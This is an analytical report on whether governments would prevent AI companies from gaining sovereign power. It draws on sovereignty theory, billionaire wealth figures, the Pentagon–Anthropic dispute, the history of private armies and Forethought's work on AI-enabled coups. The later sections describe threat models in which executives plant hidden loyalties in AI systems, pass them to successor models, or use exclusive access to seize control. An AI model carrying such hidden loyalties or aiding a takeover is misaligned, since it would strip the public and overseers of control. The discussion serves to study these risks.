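# Would the State Stop Capital from Gaining Sovereign Power through Advanced AI? The Arguments and the Historical Record

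## What it means for a private company to hold sovereign power

Sovereign power is final authority over a territory or a population. Whoever holds it makes binding rules, enforces them by force where necessary, and answers to no higher authority. States hold it almost everywhere today, but private companies have at times held something close to it. The rise of artificial intelligence (AI) has revived an old worry that capital could turn into political rule and that governments might fail to stop it. Capital here means productive assets, the money that buys them, and the firms and people who own them. Some of the people with the most to gain share this worry. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable AI models of its time). Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come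 about "almost overnight, almost by accident."

### Authority, force and wealth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines the term's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command, so a gang that robs a village lacks it even if the villagers obey. A corporate executive lacks supremacy because the executive's orders bind employees only within laws that others made. Territory means that people fall under a sovereign because of where they live, whether or not they signed a contract or bought a product. Sovereignty also has an external side, since other states must recognize a sovereign and keep out of its affairs.

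Under this definition, a company that ruled by force alone would not be sovereign until people accepted its right to rule. That test is stricter than necessary for the question about AI, because a population that cannot overrule a company has lost its say whether or not anyone considers the company legitimate. This report therefore treats a company as sovereign if it holds final authority in practice.

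The practical side of sovereignty is force. *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, defines the state as the community that successfully "claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Weber adds that others may use force, but only as far as the state permits. Security guards and military contractors therefore leave the monopoly intact as long as the government can withdraw its permission and enforce the withdrawal. The word "successfully" matters because a government can keep its legal claim to the monopoly after it has lost actual control of force.

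Wealth and influence differ from sovereign power, though they often accompany it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million by October 2026 fighting a proposed California tax on billionaires and could owe $13 billion if he lost, according to a Fortune headline that month. Brin was using his enormous wealth to buy influence over the tax because he could not block it himself, as a ruler could.

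Online platforms are harder to classify. In their review *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (2025), Maanya Singh and Anka Reuel cite the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the social scientist Vili Lehdonvirta, who argue that large technology firms hold something like sovereignty over the digital world. Lehdonvirta compares the firms to autocrats. A large platform writes rules for more people than most governments do, but its harshest penalty is usually to close an account, and a court can order it to reopen the account.

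### Five levels of private power

It helps to sort private power by how much a government can still do about it.

1. Influence over rules. Owners lobby, donate and campaign, and officials remain free to refuse them. Elon Musk, who heads the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, spent about $277 million on US politics in 2024, according to Common Dreams' *Trillionaires at the Gates*.
2. Capture of officials. Private interests choose or control the people who make and enforce the rules. In South Africa a judicial commission found that the Gupta family, who owned a business empire, had swayed the appointment of ministers under President Jacob Zuma.
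3. A state's dependence on a firm. The government needs what the firm supplies and fears its departure. Technology contributed 17.7% of Singapore's output in 2024, and Singh and Reuel argue that such reliance lets firms deter strict oversight merely by threatening to relocate. (In Singapore the dependence is on a whole industry, which is weaker than dependence on one supplier.)
4. Rule delegated by a state. A company governs under a grant that the state can in law take back, as the British East India Company did with its own army and tax collectors.
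5. Independent rule. Nobody stands above the private ruler. The Brooke family of English adventurers came near to this in Sarawak, on Borneo, where they reigned as rajahs from the 1840s, although they were a dynasty and not a company.

Legal theory has long drawn a boundary between the last two levels. *Sovereignty* (Ford, 1998) sets out the traditional doctrine, in which sovereign authority is perpetual and "not merely delegated for a time." Ford adds that critics find the doctrine hard to reconcile with how states actually work. It is also hard to apply to companies. If a government has the legal right to revoke a company's charter but would have to fight a war to do so, the company's rule is somewhere between delegated and independent.

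People often use evidence about one level of power to settle disputes about another. The US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's oil company, in 1911, but that case is weak evidence about how a contest between a state and an armed company would end. Standard Oil had money, lawyers and political friends but no army, and its hold on its refineries and pipelines rested on property rights that the courts enforced. The judges could therefore rearrange that property without anyone having to seize a refinery by force. A company with soldiers, or with machines that do soldiers' work, could keep its assets whether or not a court agreed.

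It is also a mistake to infer a higher level of power from a lower one. The East India Company governed millions of people under a British charter, but this does not show that it could have defied Britain. Similarly, a billionaire who defeats a tax bill has not shown that he could resist arrest. But the levels affect one another. A government that depends on a firm for something vital may hesitate to use powers it still has, and a captured government may never try to use them.

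The usual tools of government work on the lower levels. Antitrust law targets monopolies and agreements that restrict competition. It lets authorities block mergers, punish certain conduct and seek divestiture, an order that a firm sell or split off part of itself. After a divestiture, the owners usually stay rich because they hold shares in the pieces or receive the sale price. Regulation leaves the firm whole but constrains what it does, for instance by setting prices or requiring safety tests or disclosure. Nationalization transfers ownership or control to the government. It removes the private owner but gives officials the firm's power, which creates its own danger if the firm's product is useful for coercion. Taxation reduces the fortunes themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues for more progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in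 particular. All four tools depend on the firm obeying or on someone being able to force it to obey.

### How large the companies and fortunes are

Comparisons of companies with countries usually mix stocks and flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as a person's wealth or a company's market value. A flow is an amount over a period, such as a company's annual revenue, a government's annual budget or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Singh and Reuel correctly write that the valuations of Google, Amazon and OpenAI surpass the GDP of many small countries, but this compares a stock with a flow. A country with a GDP of $500 billion produces that much every year, while a company with a market value of $500 billion might sell $30 billion worth of services a year. Its market value reflects the profits investors expect over decades. It is fairer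 to compare a company's revenue with a government's budget, or its market value with national wealth.

The best-known comparison for AI also compares a stock with a flow. Amodei puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of the US GDP of his day. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. Amodei concedes in a note that wealth is a stock and GDP a flow, so Rockefeller did not own 2% of the country. He keeps the ratio as a benchmark of extreme concentration because national wealth is harder to measure. That seems reasonable for comparing fortunes a century apart, but the ratio does not show how a fortune compares with a government.

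Musk's fortune has since grown. InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports that Forbes ranked him the richest person in the world on 1 December 2026, with $890 billion. That is about 3% of US GDP, if GDP is the $30 trillion that Amodei's arithmetic implies, or one and a half times Rockefeller's share.

| Figure | Amount | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's fortune, 1 December 2026 | $890 billion | Stock | InternetUA |
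| Fortunes of Larry Page and Sergey Brin (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), same date | $687 billion together | Stock | InternetUA |
| Ten largest fortunes, same date | $2.8 trillion | Stock | InternetUA |
| All US political spending, 2024 | $15.9 billion | Flow | Common Dreams |
| AI industry revenue, projected | about $3 trillion a year | Flow | Amodei |
| AI industry market value, projected | about $30 trillion | Stock | Amodei |

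Whether today's richest people are richer than those of the Gilded Age, the decades of industrial fortunes after the American Civil War, depends on how wealth is measured. In a July 2025 essay for the Stone Center, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that Rockefeller was probably richer than Musk after adjusting for inflation. A year later, after SpaceX had sold shares to the public, Krugman compared the very top fortunes with total wealth and with GDP, and found wealth far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age on both measures. These measures are more relevant to power than inflation-adjusted wealth because they show how large a fortune is relative to everyone else's, rather than what it could buy.

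Fortunes held in shares are also unstable. Musk became the first person worth $1 trillion in June 2026, and AP's *Elon Musk's $1 trillion fortune* (2026) compared his wealth to national GDPs. He fell below $1 trillion less than two weeks later (Compton, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*). By October he was above it again (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*), and by December he was below it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in the month before the December ranking as his company's shares fell 25%. A government could not plan its spending around wealth this volatile. An owner who tried to spend it all at once would have to sell the shares, which would push down their price.

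Political influence, by contrast, takes only a small share of a large fortune. All spending on US politics in 2024 came to less than 2% of Musk's December fortune. According to Common Dreams, billionaires supplied $2.6 billion of the $15.9 billion total. Krugman cites a New York Times analysis that found 300 billionaires gave 19% of contributions. These figures are strong evidence of power at the first level but almost no evidence of power at the fifth.

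The AI companies' own growth could change the scale. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in about a year. His figure of $3 trillion a year in revenue is a projection for a world with much stronger AI. He starts from the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world pays for labor. A company that supplied labor at 20% of the human cost, with a quarter of the market, would take in 5% of that sum. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the projected revenue would be less than half its budget, even before the company paid its costs. It would still exceed the budgets of most national governments. That much money could buy a great deal of influence and make many states dependent on the company. Whether it could also buy independence from the strongest state depends on force and who controls it.

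### Three views and four questions

On the state-prevails view, a state will subordinate or destroy a private rival before it becomes sovereign. On the overtaking view, advanced AI could let a company grow stronger than the state or act without its consent. On the capture view, capital can rule through the state and so has no need to fight it.

The three views disagree on four questions: whether the state would want to act, notice what was happening, have the means to act, and act in time. The state-prevails view is right only if the answer to all four is yes, and its opponents disagree about which answer is no.

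People who hold the capture view point mainly to the interests that officials share with firms. Officials may profit from a firm's growth, or govern an economy that depends on it. Amodei sees an early form of this in the United States, where spending on data centers makes up a substantial part of economic growth. He thinks the shared interest already shows in technology companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's hostility to regulating AI. He runs one of the companies concerned and has lobbied for regulation, so he is a party to the dispute, but his complaint is not one that his company's commercial interest would suggest.

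The state may also struggle to notice that a company is gaining power, because the company can do so through ordinary contracts and through abilities that no outsider sees. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method even though the public could use the model, and Singh and Reuel count such secrecy among the obstacles to oversight.

A state's means of controlling a company include legal authority, armed force, and people who understand the technology well enough to give useful orders. Singh and Reuel point out that governments can restrict a firm's access to chips or cut it off from state-backed electricity grids. Whether a firm is beyond a state's control depends on the state. The United States might still be fully able to control a firm that Singapore could not do without.

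How much a delay matters depends on how the balance of force between the government and the company changes in the meantime. If the government's forces will still be stronger in ten years than anything the company commands, a late response costs the public money and perhaps leaves it with some bad laws, but the state can still win. The overtaking view supposes that the balance would shift toward the company during the delay, possibly within months, so that the government could no longer enforce an order it could have enforced at the start.

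## The view that states will not tolerate a private rival

People who hold the state-prevails view expect a government to act while it is still stronger, rather than allow such a delay. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, made the best-known recent version of this argument in *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery, March 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security, which bars its products from covered government work. Thompson called this measure extreme but argued that Amodei's own statements about AI explained it.

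### From nuclear weapons to two options

Thompson's essay moves from the bombing of Iran to nuclear weapons to Anthropic. Its steps are easier to judge in order:

1. A rule counts only where somebody has the force to make others obey it. Thompson calls international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it against strong states.
2. Some weapons limit what even the strongest state dares to do. The United States could bomb Iran, but it cannot do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
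3. Advanced AI may become a capability of that order. Thompson takes this from Amodei, who in January 2026 likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that builds such a capability and keeps the last word on its use has a power base that could rival the military.
5. The government will not tolerate an independent power of that kind.

Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei."

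Thompson grants that the models of March 2026 did not rival the US military, so the argument depends on future progress in AI. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can reject the third step and ignore the rest. The argument is more awkward for AI companies, since leaders such as Amodei, who has spent years telling the public how powerful AI will become, cannot easily reject that step.

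The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, reached the same conclusion from Weber's monopoly on force. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a government that a private militia could defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. Americans may therefore own guns but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. One bomb would not defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy a city and the military could not prevent it. Smith thinks private control of frontier AI would amount to the same thing. If only one company commanded an obedient superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth." If several companies did, a few warlords would rule and governments would survive only in name. Smith sees "no third option" for an AI company besides trying to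 overthrow the state or submitting to it.

The example of the bomb improves on Thompson's version because it shows that a company could escape control without matching the whole military. The company would only need to threaten damage that the government will not accept. A government therefore has reason to act earlier than Thompson's talk of a rival to the military suggests, but a company would also need less power to be safe from the government.

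Smith quotes a cruder prediction from Alex Karp, who heads the military software contractor Palantir. Karp expects "the nationalization of our technology" if Silicon Valley takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuses to serve the military. Public anger would drive this nationalization, so Karp could be right even if AI never rivals an army. He also had a commercial interest, because the government used Claude for classified work partly through Palantir's platform, and Palantir's customers would suffer if a supplier withdrew.

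### Whether the state will win and whether it should

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, defended the government on different grounds. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey points out that even mild-sounding contract terms require judgment. If a supplier permits autonomous weapons only for defense, somebody has to decide whether a carrier group off a hostile coast is defensive, and the supplier's terms would give an unelected executive a say in that decision.

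Thompson agrees with Luckey but describes his own argument as "much more basic and brutal", and it does not require a belief in American democracy. Either claim could be true without the other. Thompson's reasoning applies equally to China's Communist Party, which would be no more willing than Washington to host a private rival, while Luckey's principle gives an unelected party no special right to command. Luckey could also be right about who ought to decide even if the government proved too weak to insist on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* combines a claim about who holds force with one about who should, stating that the people have given the state "an effective monopoly on violence" and that only the democratic process may direct its use.

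The best objections to Luckey therefore do not weaken Thompson's prediction. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, replies that democracy requires that people be free to refuse work they think immoral. In a YouGov/Economist poll that he cites, Americans who favored letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products outnumbered those who wanted no such limits by almost two to one. These are good reasons to doubt that the government spoke for the public, but they are irrelevant to whether it would win.

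### How long it took to disarm private armies

An essay in UnHerd in February 2026 described much the same choice for AI companies as Thompson did, between serving as an instrument of the state and being "a pirate ship to be scuttled." States did eventually get rid of pirates, but they had employed them for much of the time before that.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) explains why European rulers wanted to disarm their rivals at home. Rulers needed money and men for the wars they fought to hold off competitors. A lord with castles and soldiers could supply both, but he could also rebel or join the enemy. Tilly adds an economic reason from the historian Frederic Lane, who thought violence is cheaper to produce on a large scale, so competition among its suppliers tends to give way to monopoly.

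Rulers were slow to disarm their private rivals. In England the Tudors broke up the great lords' armed bands, razed their fortresses, discouraged them from settling disputes by violence and weakened their control over their tenants. The Percys and Dacres, on the Scottish border, were harder to disarm because their armies threatened the crown but also kept out the Scots. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, and by the end of the decade Richelieu had declared a royal monopoly of force. Tilly estimates that the monopoly took another half-century to become real, and during that time nobles raised armies against the crown in the civil wars known as the Fronde. Rulers also bought off many of the rivals they could not crush, with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury. Tilly admits that his essay contains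 few illustrations and no real evidence, so it is more useful for explaining why rulers acted than for judging how often they succeeded.

Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* traces private violence across borders over six centuries and concludes that the way it is organized today is "neither timeless nor natural." Until about 1900, according to the summary of her case in Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), the international order accommodated mercenaries, pirates, merchant companies and filibusters (private adventurers, such as William Walker, who invaded foreign countries). States at first benefited from using them and moved against them only gradually. By 1900, according to the summary in Posthegemony (2006), piracy was an international crime, filibustering was illegal, and states had abolished privateering, the licensed raiding of enemy ships. The chartered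 companies had disbanded or, like the Hudson's Bay Company, become ordinary businesses. Most of what survived, such as the French Foreign Legion, was under state command.

This history supports the prediction that states eventually prevail, but it fits badly with the idea that they find private armed power intolerable, because they tolerated and licensed it for as long as it was useful. A defender can answer that those states were still building a monopoly on force, whereas the United States already has one, along with a standing army, police and tax collectors. That is a good answer, and it is also a reason not to expect a modern government to need half a century to subdue a private rival. But the Percys were useful against the Scots, and a government that fears falling behind China in AI may similarly leave a company with more power than it would like because the company helps it keep up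 with China.

### Bremmer, Walt and the technology companies

In 2021 two political scientists argued over whether large technology companies had begun to displace states. Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, claimed in *Foreign Affairs* that a handful of them rivaled states in geopolitical influence. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) gives two reasons. The companies dominate digital space, where people increasingly live their lives and governments have little control. They also supply the infrastructure that economies and governments run on, from cloud computing to payment systems. Bremmer did not think states were helpless, and in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* he allowed that the companies' takeover of state functions was "to some extent a policy choice."

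Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy* that states would win. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces his main reasons. The number of states has grown steadily since 1945, because peoples without a state still want one. In an emergency, people turn to the government, not to the head of Apple. Governments give companies limited liability and legal personhood, and can also cut off their supplies, as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei found when it suddenly could not buy chips. Only states decide when to fight, and their citizens go to war for them. Walt also thought that digital territory matters less than physical territory: "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional" (quoted in *Thoughts in Between*).

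Daniel Drezner sided with Walt a year later in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. Marxists say the state depends structurally on capital, and Drezner replied that capital also depends structurally on the state. His example was Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk needed Saudi money, which raised the prospect of a US security review, and he had to stay on good terms with European regulators and perhaps with China. Drezner also cited a TikTok insider who said the Chinese government would rather see the company die than let an American firm buy it.

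Bremmer returned to the subject in May 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. He reports that governments had regained some power through export bans and industrial policy, and that China had brought its technology sector under control. But he also describes an episode from the war in Ukraine that is hard to reconcile with Thompson's argument. Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval forces with drones. Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Erin Lockwood quotes a senior Pentagon official who later recalled "a whole series of meetings" about what to do, in Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a collection of short essays by political scientists.

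Musk had vetoed a military operation by a country that the United States was arming, and the government neither destroyed SpaceX nor removed him. Turning down a request for satellite coverage falls far short of ruling anyone, and shows only the power of a supplier on whom a state depends, the third of the five levels. Anthropic's refusal was of the same kind, but Thompson treated it as the start of a rival power that the government could not accept. The two cases suggest that governments have considerable choice about which refusals to tolerate.

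By 2025 Bremmer no longer saw a contest between companies and governments. He thought several leading technology figures had stopped trying to escape the state and were trying to capture it. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, writing in the collection by Atal and colleagues, see the same closeness but think the state controls the companies, which they describe as "anything but independent from the US state." Neither account describes the fight between states and companies that Walt expected states to win.

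### From motive to success

Thompson writes that if a private company had nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company." This is surely right, but a state can have an incentive to destroy a company without being able to do it. Smith is more careful, writing that no one should expect a nation-state not to *try* to seize control of frontier AI.

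In Thompson's own example, the United States had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of North Korea's hands and was far more powerful, but North Korea built them anyway, and Washington has had to accept them. North Korea did have advantages that no American company has, including an army, a border and a government that controlled its population. Arresting an executive in San Francisco would be much easier than disarming North Korea. Still, the case shows that a state may have to tolerate a weapon it had called intolerable if it fails to stop a rival from getting it.

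The historical record also makes states' success against private rivals look more certain than it was, because historians mostly study the states that survived. Suppose ten kings each faced a lord with an army, and four of the kings lost and their kingdoms broke up. A historian who studied the six remaining kingdoms would find that each king had disarmed his lord, and might conclude that kings always do. Tilly's main cases are England and France, which both survived. Some Asian states lost territory to a private rival, the East India Company.

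A defender can narrow the claim to say that a strong state can control a company based on its own soil. The East India Company's directors were in Britain, where the government could act against them and no Indian ruler could. The narrower claim still covers the United States and China, but the defender has to give up the general law that states prevail. Smaller countries that buy their AI from abroad are closer to the position of the Indian rulers.

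Timing is the weakest part of the argument. The government has little reason to move against a company while it is weak, and doing so may be too dangerous once the company is strong enough to resist. The government has to act in between, and the faster AI improves, the shorter that period is. Smith expects governments to try to take control as soon as AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Yet later in the same essay he complains that governments have not regulated AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, even though he thinks they are about to become some of the most powerful weapons ever made. He thinks this is because nobody has yet used them in a terrible attack, just as few people saw airliners as weapons before September 11, 2001. If he is right, governments may also be late in noticing the danger from the companies.

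Officials also depend on the companies for much of what they know. Adam Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that the frontier labs have most of the insight into the models' strengths and weaknesses. Seth Herd, in the 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, thinks governments will certainly want control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but he leaves open whether they will act in time. In the precedents he gives, the US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had moderate success with missile technology, and failed to control cryptography. Software is more like cryptography than uranium, but frontier models need large data centers, which are easier to find than either.

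The best defense of the view that the state would prevail is that AI companies are within its physical reach. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which do business with the military, and its staff are subject to American law. A government could cut off a building's electricity without understanding the model running inside. Herd concludes that AI would have to advance very fast for a company to escape a government that can reach the company's leaders, provided that "the full government is motivated". Until officials are convinced of the danger, their stronger position won't stop the company.

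### Coercion and its costs

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, sharply criticized the government in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He accepts that a military should probably not let a supplier set policy limits on it. But two administrations had agreed to Anthropic's terms, and the department could have responded more mildly by canceling the contract, advising its contractors to avoid such terms, or writing a new procurement rule. Instead, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Ball believes that Hegseth almost surely lacked this power, and he calls the announcement an attempt at "corporate murder." In his view, it showed every company that its property was safe only while it agreed to the government's terms. He expects investors to charge AI companies more for capital and foreign customers to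 look for alternatives. He also warns against equating government control with democratic control.

Thompson could accept nearly all of this and keep his prediction, since a state can crush a rival and damage itself in the process. Ball's account even partly supports the view that the state prevails, because it shows officials willing to exceed their legal powers against a company that posed no military threat. But it also shows how coercion can weaken a state. A government that relies on private investment for its AI loses some of that investment if it frightens investors, and a company under attack finds allies. OpenAI and Microsoft, Anthropic's competitors, supported its challenge to the designation. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the courts had not settled the matter by late May 2026. A California court had temporarily blocked the ban on using Claude, while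 an appeals court in Washington looked likely to uphold the designation.

Wiblin answers the charge that Anthropic was naive to resist a stronger opponent. He accuses Thompson of sliding from predicting how powerful actors behave to saying that everyone should accept that behavior. The accusation has some basis, since Thompson writes that "might still makes right" and tells Anthropic to align itself with reality. But defenders of the view that the state would prevail can drop the claim that people should accept this.

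Wiblin's other objection is harder to answer. If the government had really feared a private power on the scale of nuclear weapons, he argues, it would have dealt with the whole industry, proposed legislation and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, it punished one company over a contract, then took its business to OpenAI and accepted terms for ending the contract that it had supposedly found unacceptable from Anthropic. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that other companies could supply similar models, and that the main obstacle to switching was connecting them to classified systems. Ball adds that the administration believed AI progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. These points suggest that the dispute is weak evidence of how a government would treat a company it saw as a true rival.

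Tilly's work suggests a reply. In his account, the rulers who disarmed their lords wanted to get the better of their competitors, and created national states only as a by-product. A modern government might likewise have petty reasons for suppressing each company that defies it, and still end up with no rivals.

This would protect the state only from companies that defy it openly. A company could let the military use its models for any "lawful purpose", as OpenAI agreed to do, and grow more capable every year without provoking anyone. Thompson's first option has the same weakness, because a company that gave up the final say over how its models are used would keep building them, and the government would have to trust that it was still obeying.

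## The view that an AI company could outgrow or bypass the state

People who hold the overtaking view think a company could obey the government until advanced AI meant it no longer had to. In their view, the company might either outgrow the state, by producing so much that the government's own resources were small by comparison, or bypass it, by controlling the AI systems that the government had come to rely on. In both cases, AI would have to do work for which rulers and company owners have always needed other people.

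### Why seizing power has needed so many people

Even dictators need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going, according to Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn the public, so anyone who wants to overthrow a government has to win many of them over, or at least persuade them to stand aside.

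Some coups have needed very few active participants. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explains such cases using the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win, and a small group can succeed by convincing the rest of the army that it has already won. But the group then has to run the country, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many people were dissatisfied with it. In the United States, soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution, so a plotter would find it very hard to convince them that a coup had succeeded.

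Large companies and projects need cooperation too. Amazon has about 1.5 million workers, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into labor, because people have particular skills, they object to some kinds of work, and very large organizations become inefficient. If AI could do any job, its owner could pay for more computing power and run more copies. This would make it much easier to turn wealth into sovereign power. Musk could not use his fortune to raise a rebel army today, because thousands of people would have to agree to join and somebody would report it. An owner who used robots as soldiers would not need those people to agree.

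Ordinary people would also lose influence over their governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that could do without its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them, and they could no longer pressure it with a general strike.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will leave authoritarian rulers less secure. A state can threaten human agents with prison, but it cannot frighten or punish an AI system, so "machine loyalty" would not be real loyalty. This is a good objection if AI systems turn out to be unreliable. But a ruler only needs a machine to follow orders, and a system without fear or conscience may do that better than a conscript. If the machines did rebel, the ruler would lose power, but the public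 would not necessarily regain it.

The argument in Forethought's April 2025 report is about AI well beyond the systems of that time. Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Someone who expects AI to master office work long before robots can replace infantry should worry more about routes to power that need only software and money than about private armies.

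### Who could control the AI labor

If AI does the work, power depends on whose instructions it follows. The Forethought authors identify three risk factors that could leave a very small group in control: AI workforces that are openly loyal to a few leaders, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. (Loyalty here means only that a system puts one person's instructions above the law and everyone else's.)

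A head of state is in the best position to demand loyalty from AI systems openly. A president could say that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. During a confrontation with China, there might be little time to argue about how the robots should respond to illegal orders. Unlike some soldiers, a robot would refuse such an order only if somebody had trained it to. Davidson told AXRP that a president could do all this openly by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. A chief executive could demand the same obedience from the AI systems that replaced a company's staff, but would gain control only of the company.

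There is already some reason to worry about elected leaders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralized data and weak oversight, also appear outside dictatorships. These features do not depend on advanced AI.

Hadshar argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that although armies usually adopt new technology slowly, critics may not have time to object. She said the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Slow adoption worries her more than steady adoption would, because a military that had bought little AI would have little practice in checking it when a crisis forced rapid adoption.

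A company's executives have no claim to command the army, so they would have to hide what they were doing. The Forethought paper describes hypothetical AI systems that appear to serve their users but secretly work for someone else. The danger grows once AI systems develop their own successors. An executive who controlled one generation could have it pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, and the government might eventually buy systems that would obey the executive in a crisis.

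This route is harder than the president's. In 2025 developers could train AI to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson points out that an executive could not be sure of escaping detection, because somebody might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. An automated military would also contain hundreds of different AI systems, and he does not know whether one company could gain control of enough of them. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that an executive who could hide a loyalty in an AI would have to wonder whether the AI was hiding one of its own. Davidson accepts that this fear might make executives more cautious, but he thinks the companies may not be worried enough to keep their systems out of the military.

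Exclusive access, by contrast, comes to a company in the normal course of business. It has its best model before anyone else does, and it may have good safety reasons to keep some abilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public. If AI also replaces the company's researchers, a few executives could be the only people with full use of it. A head of state would have to take this access from the companies, for instance by merging their work into one government project. Whoever had exclusive access would get better advice on strategy, law and persuasion than any opponent could. They could also use it to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems or to get openly loyal ones adopted.

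This advantage lasts only as long as rivals stay behind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. Three companies are still much safer than one. Davidson thinks even two independent developers would give much of the protection, since each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties and the military could use both. But the Forethought authors expect the number of leading developers to fall, because costs are rising and the first company to automate its research might pull far ahead.

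Competition also protects the public better against a chief executive than against a president. Davidson says a few competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse if the president demanded AI without safeguards. This is a problem for the state-prevails view, because a government that took over AI development to stop a company from becoming sovereign could give its own leader exclusive access, which might leave the public just as powerless.

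Davidson, a leading proponent of this argument, guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by a president or a company, was about 10%, and called the number "very made up."

### How a small lead could grow

A company might also become stronger than the state by growing, without deceiving anyone or breaking the law. In ordinary exponential growth, output rises by a steady percentage each year, so if two economies both grow at 3%, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if the percentage kept rising. AI and robots could make it rise because an economy could use its output to build more of them, and they would then produce more output.

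They illustrate this with a toy formula in which output at time t, say in years, is e^(t^n), where e is about 2.718 and n is greater than 1. Suppose one group is c years ahead of another on the same curve. The ratio of its output to the other's is then

R(t) = e^((t + c)^n − t^n).

If n were 1, this ratio would stay constant at e^c. With n = 2 and a head start of one year, the exponent becomes 2t + 1. The leader's output is then 2.7 times the other group's at the start, about 20 times after one year, and nearly 150 times after two. The leader is ahead only because it started earlier, since its methods are no better than its rival's.

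An example with steady growth rates gives a better sense of how long a government might have. Suppose a firm produces 1% of an economy's output and doubles its production every year, while the other 99% grows at 3% a year. If the firm starts at 1 unit of output, after t years it produces 2^t units and everyone else produces 99 × 1.03^t. The two are equal when (2/1.03)^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(2/1.03), or about 6.9 years. After seven years the firm produces 128 units and everyone else produces 122.

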